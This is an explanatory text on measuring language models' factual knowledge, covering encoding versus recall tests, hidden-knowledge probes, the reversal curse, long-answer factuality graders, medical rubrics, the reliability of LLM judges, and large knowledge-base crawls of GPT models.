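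Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it reads the passage and then answers a direct question about the bassist. Four more questions test recall without the passage. In two of them the model has to name the bassist, and in the other two it has to name the band Paterson formed. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded more naturally. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

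Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, which produced more than 4 million responses. A model passes a question if it gets more than half of its gradable responses right. It has encoded a fact if it passes either encoding question without reasoning, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Combining these results gives five profiles.

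| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

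GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, so most of their errors were failures to recall facts they had encoded. The newer GPT-5.2 encoded only 92.1 percent, less than GPT-5 or even GPT-4.1. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the smallest model to 23 percent in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a recall failure can only happen with a fact the model has encoded.

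Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one question out of two, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If it had an 80 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode 96 percent of facts and know only 41 percent, with recall questions that were no harder. Real passes are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. A gap also remains when recall requires passing only the two direct questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17 percent of the facts it had encoded.

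Recall was worst for rare facts, which Calderon and colleagues took from the least-visited fifth of the pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of these facts, compared with 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Low scores on obscure subjects in other tests may therefore partly reflect poor recall, at least for recent large models.

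### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions requires a derivation, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Reasoning also made the trained models more consistent, which would not happen if it only made their answers more varied and so more likely to include a correct one. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason and were only prompted to think step by step, became less consistent.

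The recovery figures are probably somewhat too high. A model that narrowly fails one of four questions might pass all four on a second attempt, with or without reasoning. The calculation also leaves out facts that a model knew without reasoning but got wrong with it, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly overstates performance.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such simple questions. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than from what the text says. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and adding more of it beyond about 2,000 tokens made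 the results worse.

Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of facts from the model's reasoning and removed any statement that revealed the answer. When they gave the model this list and switched reasoning off, it regained most of the improvement. But reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Saying that a model was tested "with reasoning" still does not fully describe the test. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that by default they do not reason about stored facts as well as they can.

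### Does the encoding test measure storage?

The passages in WikiProfile average 116 words and may contain clues, so a model could work out some missing answers without having stored them. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off for the encoding questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject easy blanks, such as "Chinese cuisine" after a dish's Chinese name. But what Gemini rates as easy may not match what other models can guess. Testing the models on passages they can't have seen would directly measure how often they can work out the answer from clues. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used such passages in a study of uncertainty, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, taking them from Wikipedia articles created after their models' training data ended.

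Correct guesses would inflate the encoded share just as blind guesses inflate a multiple-choice score. If GPT-5 could correctly guess 20 percent of the facts it hadn't stored, its observed 95.3 percent would still mean it had stored 94 percent. It would have to guess about 77 percent of them correctly to bring the stored share down to 80 percent. Clues that strong seem unlikely, because the smallest Gemma 3 model was given the same passages and encoded only 14 percent of the facts, although a larger model can make better use of a clue. The result for the leading models therefore probably holds. For the smallest model, a guess rate of just 10 percent would reduce the stored share from 14 to 5 percent.

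A pass is harder to interpret. A model that has memorized a passage may complete it with "Bobby Paterson" without having stored the fact in a form that any ordinary question could retrieve. Calderon and colleagues would still count the fact as encoded. Reasoning recovers about half of such facts, so many of them must be retrievable, but the rest may not be.

The 95 to 98 percent also applies only to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and each fact had to have a single answer in both directions. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that the findings may not carry over to other sources. A test of facts about minor court rulings or local history could find far more that the models have not stored.

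### Looking for facts the model doesn't say

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the model's internal activity. They collected many candidate answers to each question, paired every correct one with every wrong one, and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it will generate the answer or reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. If the probe gives a higher K than any external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

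One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidate answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. K was 0.375 when answers were scored by the probability of generating them, because "BMW" was by far the most probable. It was 0.625 when the model was asked to verify each answer, and 1 with the probe, even though the model had never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

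The full study covered three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9 percent of questions. For 7.2 percent of questions, the probe did this and the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

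Some of the 9 percent could be luck. If a model has produced nine different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the correct answer first 10 percent of the time. But luck would not explain why the probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation.

The study also covered only three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four relations. The probe needed training on separate questions with known answers, so it may have learned something about what correct answers to such questions look like. The most important limit for mapping knowledge is that each question had only one wording. Drawing a thousand samples from one prompt reduces the effect of randomness in the replies but doesn't correct for a bad prompt. Calderon and colleagues suggest that seemingly hidden knowledge may be facts that the right prompt or context would bring out.

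### The reversal curse

The reversed questions in WikiProfile test for the reversal curse, a weakness that Berglund and colleagues documented and named in 2023. Models that had learned "A is B" from training text often failed questions that gave B and asked for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a fair question. For example, several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so asking which film premiered there has no single answer. Calderon and colleagues added the director's name to this question.

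The effect persists in newer models, though it is fairly small. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74 percent. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower recall on reversed questions.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine models. They infer that models store the link in both directions and that only recall fails. Part of this result may be due to wrong options that are easy to rule out. In the Love and Money example, the reversed question names "Friends Again" as the members' former band and also lists it as an option, so a model can eliminate it without knowing the answer.

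*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the problem and found that they worked only when the training explicitly required the model to predict the answer to the reversed question. Even then, the model's internal activity looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a compatible mathematical proof that training a simplified model on forward facts alone teaches it nothing about the reverse. Both accounts could be right if ordinary text states many facts in both orders, one more often than the other. In any case, it is safer to map the two directions as separate questions.

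### Wording and language

Calderon and colleagues compared the Wikipedia-like and natural versions of the WikiProfile questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording on overall success. These tests can miss differences on individual facts. If a model answered correctly about 100 facts only in the first wording and about 100 others only in the second, its success rates would be identical, although its answers about 200 facts depended on the wording. The researchers had also screened every question for clarity, which people typing into a chatbot don't do.

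Language has a clearer effect. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports on 30 models that answered the same trivia questions in six languages. Accuracy often differed between languages, even for models trained on all six. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the accuracy of several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages.

A wrong answer in one language may come from noise or from a consistent error. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes asking Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation described in a Hindi document, was established. The model answered correctly in Hindi but often wrongly in Hebrew. Combining many Hebrew answers would recover the right year if they scatter around it, but not if they cluster around another year.

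Measuring agreement between languages can also mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answers in both languages still scores perfect agreement. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a paper on judging whether claims are true, instead takes the claims a model gets right in English and calculates the share it also gets right in another language. Suppose a model judges 50 of 100 claims correctly in both languages, 20 only in English, and 30 in neither. Its verdicts agree on 80 percent of the claims, but of the 70 claims it gets right in English, it gets only 50, or 71 percent, right in the other language.

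### What to record for each fact

An entry in a knowledge map should state the prompts used, the languages, the number of tries, whether the model could reason, and the rule for counting a fact as known. The map also needs separate categories for facts the model recalls directly, facts it recalls only with reasoning, and facts it reproduces only when given the surrounding passage. Facts that no method elicited should be labelled "not elicited" rather than "not known", because the test can't establish that the model doesn't know them.

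A user sees the same wrong answer whether the model never stored a fact or stored it but can't retrieve it. Developers need to tell these failures apart because they require different fixes. More training data may supply a missing fact, but it won't necessarily help the model retrieve one it has already stored. Telling them apart is expensive. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling one leading model on their 2,150 facts at about $500, or 23 cents per fact. At that price, a million facts would cost more than $230,000.

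## Grading long answers

When people ask a chatbot to describe someone's life, explain a disease or advise them on a lease, the reply can run to several paragraphs, and no single reference answer exists for it. Two good biographies of the same person may not share a sentence. A biography can also mix true statements with false ones, trivial ones and opinions that nobody could check, and still leave out what the person is famous for. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that about 40 percent of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT combined supported and unsupported information.

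Graders usually split a factual text into claims and check each one. For explanations and advice, they more often use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do. LLM judges do most of the grading in both cases.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Suppose a model writes the following about an invented botanist:

> Elin Marstad was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1871. She published a flora of the Lofoten Islands in 1903 and drew its plates herself. She turned down a chair in Uppsala and learned Icelandic at sixty. She died in 1940. Her life remains an inspiration.

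First, a language model splits the text into claims and replaces each "she" with the name, so each claim makes sense on its own. It drops the last sentence, which is an opinion. Next, software searches Wikipedia or the web for each claim and collects the most relevant passages. Finally, an LLM judge compares each claim with its passages and gives a verdict.

| Claim about Marstad | Evidence found | Verdict |
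|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | An encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported |
| She was Norwegian | The same entry agrees | Supported |
| She was born in Bergen | The same entry agrees | Supported |
| She was born in 1871 | The same entry agrees | Supported |
| She published a flora of the Lofoten Islands | A library catalogue lists it | Supported |
| She published it in 1903 | The catalogue gives 1903 | Supported |
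| She drew its plates | Nothing either way | Unverifiable |
| She turned down a chair in Uppsala | Nothing either way | Unverifiable |
| She learned Icelandic at sixty | Nothing either way | Unverifiable |
| She died in 1940 | The entry gives 1946 | Refuted |

Precision is the share of supported claims among those the evidence settles, here 6/7, or 86 percent. The true rate is the share of supported claims among all claims, 6/10, or 60 percent. The unverifiable share is 3/10, or 30 percent. If the seven settled verdicts are right, the share of claims that are actually true lies between 60 percent (if all three unverifiable claims are false) and 90 percent (if all are true).

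Papers define these terms differently. FActScore and many later methods use "precision" to mean supported claims divided by all claims, which is called the true rate here, so the same answer can have a precision of 60 percent in one paper and 86 percent in another.

### What a two-way verdict hides

Many graders give only two verdicts, supported and unsupported. Under this system, the Marstad biography scores 60 percent, the same as a biography with six supported claims and four refuted ones. A reader can't tell from the score that the sources contradict only one claim in the Marstad biography but four in the other.

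The merged category can consist almost entirely of unverifiable claims. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had three people check 320 claims from models' answers against Google search results. They found 176 supported (55 percent), 9 contradicted (2.8 percent) and 135 inconclusive (42 percent). By the definitions above, precision is 95 percent, the true rate is 55 percent, and the share actually true is anywhere from 55 to 97 percent. Because so few claims were contradicted, the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive groups for their later experiments. Merging makes the judge's task simpler, but the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged group.

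Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims that annotators had marked "not supported" in biographies by PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine. Single sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had inferred the error from a whole page, often because it lacked something it should have contained if the claim were true. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one involved an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three were annotation errors.

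Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. If a film's page has a full cast list and an actor isn't on it, she probably wasn't in the film. But a short encyclopedia entry on a botanist wouldn't normally mention that she learned Icelandic. As with short answers, such gaps can make a model look weaker on obscure subjects than it is. ChatGPT's score in FActScore fell from 80 percent for the most common names to 16 percent for the rarest. Most of that drop may well be real, but with only two verdicts we can't tell how much of it comes from thin evidence.

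### From FActScore to current practice

FActScore established the basic method in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split the biographies into short claims, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI 71.5 percent. The score leaves out biographies that a model declined to write, and ChatGPT declined 14 percent of them. Every claim counts equally, and claims that the annotators considered irrelevant count as failures. Without those claims, ChatGPT would have scored about 65 percent and PerplexityAI about 85 percent. PerplexityAI's score would have risen more because it often copied irrelevant search results.

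Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker. It tends to miss facts that are recorded elsewhere but not on the subject's own page. For example, the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is named on the film's Wikipedia page but not on the page for the actor Lanny Flaherty.

SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead. It rewrites each claim to stand alone and, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), labels it supported, irrelevant or unsupported. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims about a specific event or state and skips advice, fiction and opinions. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can work out who "she" refers to without a separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues' annotators preferred its list of claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons.

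*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested FActScore and SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct. FActScore agreed with that verdict on 70.0 percent of claims and SAFE on 84.5 percent, but SAFE took 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per biography. The researchers' own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with the majority verdict on 89.3 percent of claims, and took 7 minutes and cost 7 cents per biography. The researchers think SAFE sometimes erred because Google's short snippets lacked context.

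VeriScore is still in use, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, describes a version that runs on GPT-5. Current research is mostly about how finely to split a text and how to limit the computation needed. *ElementCheck* (2026) keeps whole sentences as the unit because checking every element of a long text separately takes a lot of computation.

### How splitting and length change the score

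The number of claims in a sentence is partly the grader's choice. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If an answer has one true sentence and one false one, and each counts as one claim, 50 percent of its claims are true. If the grader splits the true sentence into four claims and leaves the false one whole, the figure rises to 80 percent.

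Splitting an answer into claims too finely or too coarsely can distort its grade. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a grader separates the population figure from the year and the exclusion, it may search for the wrong number. If it keeps the sentence whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim unsupported. TriQua checks the claim with its context but scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so an answer with only the year wrong gets two thirds of the credit. It also counts repeated information once, so an answer that repeats a footballer's club with every trophy he won there gets credit for the club only once.

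Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with two other ways of splitting on 157 ChatGPT biographies. Across five language models, the scores from all three methods correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.91 and differed from them by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. The choice among these methods therefore makes fairly little difference for biographies. However, the human scores came from the FActScore data, which relied on Wikipedia, so a method can match them closely and still reject true claims that Wikipedia omits.

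Removing repetition doesn't stop a model from padding an answer with safe facts. If the Marstad biography also contained ten different but obvious claims, such as that she was a person and that Bergen is in Norway, its true rate would rise from 60 to 80 percent. A model can also raise its true rate by saying less. A biography that gave only her profession, nationality, birthplace and birth year would score 100 percent, even though it left out the book that made her notable.

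Length also affects the accuracy of real models. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of true claims fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500. For other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put errors into the first sentence and let the model continue. The share of true claims in the remaining sentences hardly changed. Accuracy fell more with length when the model wrote about one subject than when it covered several, which suggests that it uses its most reliable facts first.

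A longer answer can therefore have a lower true rate and still give the reader much more information. If a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, these figures imply 4.8 times as many supported claims and 8.6 times as many unsupported ones. Testers who compare two models should ask both for the same length, or they may measure how much each model tends to write.

SAFE and VeriScore also reward answers for containing enough supported claims. If an answer has S supported claims out of C, and a full answer should have at least K, then

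P = S/C, R = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

With K = 12, the full Marstad biography has P = 0.60 and R = 0.50, and scores 55 percent. The four-claim version has P = 1 and R = 0.33, and scores 50 percent, so it now scores slightly lower than the full biography.

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared, so adding a few models that make many claims can lower the other models' scores. R also measures only quantity. Twelve trivial but true claims would get a perfect score even if none of them mentioned the flora. To measure omissions properly, a grader needs an independent list of what the answer should contain.

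### Rubrics for explanations and advice

A rubric provides such a list. It also suits answers whose quality depends on more than separate facts, such as medical advice. The best-known example is HealthBench, published by OpenAI in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each criterion as a statement that carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks as met or not met.

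Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A rubric might give 10 points for advising them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, 6 for listing the signs of internal bleeding, and 4 for asking which blood thinner they take. It might also deduct 8 points for recommending a dose. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 16 of 20 points, or 80 percent.

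If the same answer also claimed that ibuprofen stays in the body for a month, it would still score 80 percent, because no criterion covers that claim. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports tests of this weakness on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The rubrics were most likely to catch an error inserted into an answer when a criterion directly addressed the altered fact. A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers more, but whether it catches an error depends on what the judge knows. Checking the answer's claims separately would catch some of the errors the rubric misses.

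The points assigned to each criterion in a rubric matter as much as the criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. It awards 5 points each for the filename, a reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation, so a memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 out of 16. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for setting points by hand without clearly explaining why one criterion should count for more than another.

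The criteria can also be wrong or vague. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 criteria of the related HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 had none, 28 contradicted one, and 9 concerned matters on which the guidelines acknowledged a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model made these comparisons, and *Position* allows for an error rate of up to 3 percent. Vague criteria are harder to check against guidelines. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the judge to decide how much certainty is too much.

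Some qualities may not break down into criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study of expert legal work in which choosing the better of two answers worked substantially better than scoring each with a rubric. But such a comparison only ranks answers, and a knowledge map also has to show whether the better answer is good enough to use.

### Repeatable judges, agreeing judges and correct judges

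An LLM judge can give the same verdicts every time, agree with other judges and still be wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. When they ran it twice within minutes, it gave the same verdicts both times on every repeated item. Yet on the seven sets of items where most criteria had several levels, one version matched the human label only 41 to 70 percent of the time.

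A model judge's scores can also become less repeatable when the grading scale changes. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores for the same material on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. It measured agreement across the scales with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 if the scores are identical after conversion to a common scale. The average was 0.95 for toxic text but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. Two studies that use different scales may therefore get different results from the same judge.

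The researchers also had 12 graduate students rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Average human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). With so few items, the difference between 0–5 and 0–100 could easily be chance, and 0–10 gave the best agreement on chatbot answers. Agreement depended far more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but 0.517 for chatbot answers.

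Panels of LLM judges also became less reliable on subjective tasks. Here the figures show how steady the panel's average score is:

| Task, scored 0–5 | 12 people | 6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 |

The human panel had twice as many members as the model panel, which makes its average steadier. After a standard correction for panel size, the figures for six people are about 0.82 and 0.87 on the last two tasks, still well above those for the models. The model panel reached 0.944 over all six benchmarks together, because the models' agreement on some tasks masked their disagreement on others.

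Comparing judges with people can mislead too. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets contained long answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. The judges matched the human labels 65 to 72 percent of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the labels 68 percent of the time. No judge did significantly better than this rule, so agreement at that level doesn't show that a judge has assessed the content.

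Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar limit in judging interpretations of interviews with teachers. People rated 60 one-sentence interpretations by five models. An LLM judge broadly agreed with these raters about which models did better, but its scores differed substantially from theirs in size, and it had particular trouble with non-literal meaning. The researchers recommend using such judges to screen out poor models but not to replace human readers.

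### Length, position and self-preference

LLM judges make some errors systematically. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the judges favoured longer answers and options that came later in a list, put fluent style ahead of accuracy, and gave unusually high scores to their own writing. They also cite a test in which leading judges gave inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

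Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. A tester can show the same two answers in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same one each time, or have the judge score each answer separately. Length bias is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better. It helps to ask all models for answers of the same length, and to compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for short and long answers.

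Using another developer's model as the judge may not be enough to prevent self-preference. DeShong and colleagues cite research linking the preference to how familiar a text seems to the judge, and models from different developers can write in similar ways. In their own test, five judges scored two small models that coach dental hygiene students, and none met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family. That is reassuring for this application, though the test could have missed a small bias.

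### Why more judges may not help

A common response to these problems is to combine the verdicts of several judges, which works well if their errors are independent. In that case, three judges who are each wrong 20 percent of the time produce a wrong majority only 10.4 percent of the time. If they are always wrong about the same answers, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. If J judges' errors each have variance σ² and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

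σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Suppose a single judge's typical error is 10 points and the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.5. Averaging five judges' scores reduces the error to 7.7 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 7.1. If the errors were independent, five judges would reduce it to 4.5. If every judge marks answers 8 points too low, the average will also be 8 points too low, however many judges there are.

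Rao and Callison-Burch tested how far judges' errors overlap, using 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion from seven benchmarks. They compared three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Decider and a similar model called Jev. On all seven sets that mostly used several grading levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The researchers then checked how the three LLM judges had marked the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of these sets. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if the judges had erred independently. For Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

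Some of these "errors" are debatable. Of the 72 from sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges may also have lacked guidance that the raters had, because they read the researchers' version of each rubric instead of the raters' original instructions. Still, the middle verdict of a jury did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge in any condition.

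DeShong and colleagues cite an earlier study with a better result, in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did. So juries can work, but models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. To check, a tester has to compare the judges' errors on answers that people have graded.

### People disagree too

Defenders of LLM judges rightly reply that human graders are imperfect too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had marked the same criterion for the same answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. If they had marked criteria as met at random, at the overall rate of 77 percent, they would have disagreed in about 35 percent, so their agreement is well above chance but far from complete.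 Physicians also disagree outside AI evaluation. The paper cites a study in which pathologists agreed on 75 percent of breast biopsies overall, but on only 48 percent of borderline ones.

HealthBench used these physicians' judgements to check GPT-4.1, the model that grades the benchmark. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55 to 75 percent of the time, the same range as physicians agreed with each other. HealthBench appears to have measured this agreement differently from the 22.5 percent above. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Marking everything as met would score only about 0.44.

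People agree much more about single claims than about the quality of advice. In FActScore, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on the model. Song and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on 82 percent of the 50 claims they checked together. This is a good reason to check an answer claim by claim when it consists mainly of facts.

An LLM judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could reasonably replace one physician, but five such judges couldn't necessarily replace five. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their marks, and about 82 percent was specific to the case. Physicians don't all make the same mistakes, so asking more of them gives a steadier verdict, and their disagreement shows which answers are borderline. When LLM judges share an error, they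 agree with each other, so there is no disagreement to show that an answer is borderline.

Better questions might reduce the disagreement a little. Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, such as a patient's other medications. They disagreed no more often than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain.

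## Letting the model choose what to say

The tests described so far use questions or subjects that a person chose. A knowledge crawl needs only a starting subject. A program asks the model for facts about it, then asks about the people, places and things those facts mention, and keeps going. This can reveal knowledge that no test writer thought to ask about. The idea is recent. Ghosh and colleagues describe a crawl from 2023 that went two steps from each starting subject and collected fewer than 100 facts. Crawls since then have collected up to 100 million facts.

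### How a crawl works

GPTKB, the first crawl on that scale, stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Hu and colleagues built it with a procedure that can be written in six steps:

1. Put a starting subject, called the seed, in a queue.
2. Take the next subject from the queue and ask the model for everything it knows about it, as triples.
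3. Have the model pick out the named entities (people, organisations, places, works) among the objects of those triples, leaving out dates, numbers and phrases.
4. Add any entity that has not come up before to the back of the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the crawl reaches a set limit.
6. Merge duplicate entities and relations.

New entities go to the back of the queue, so the crawl finishes everything one link from the seed before it moves on to entities two links away.

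The seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 described a machine for linking documents together. GPT-4o-mini's triples about him included his affiliation with MIT and his birth in Everett, Massachusetts. The program added both names to the queue, but not the number of his children, which the model got wrong by one. It then asked about MIT and Everett in the same way. An answer about MIT might name its home city and some famous graduates, all of which would join the queue. Alan Turing appeared two steps from Bush, and Kyoto appeared three steps away.

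The wording of the request affects how many facts the model gives. In early trials the model gave answers of similar length for famous and obscure subjects, so Hu and colleagues told it that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10. In the finished crawl, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. The number of triples about a subject is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about it. The count also varied when the researchers repeated the same request. Out of 100 answers about Vannevar Bush, 52 had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38.

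They also told the model to return an empty list if it did not know a subject or if the subject was not a named entity. It did so for half of the 5.8 million subjects in the crawl.

### Three crawls of OpenAI's models

The group has since repeated the exercise with two stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for GPTKB 2.0.

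| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples graded true by software | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The sizes don't show how much each model knows, because Hu and colleagues stopped the first two crawls at layer 10, before either had run out of subjects. Both crawls produced about 100 million triples, although the models differ greatly in strength. Hu and colleagues also expect GPTKB 2.0 to lack many obscure entities and facts.

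GPTKB 2.0 is smaller partly because it handles names better. The earlier crawls identified an entity mainly by its name, so they listed "River Elbe" and "Elbe River" separately and merged the city of Munich with the 2005 film *Munich*. In the new version, GPT-5.1 writes a short description of each entity. When "Munich" appears as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a second model compares it with the existing entry, described as the capital of Bavaria, and starts a new entry for the film.

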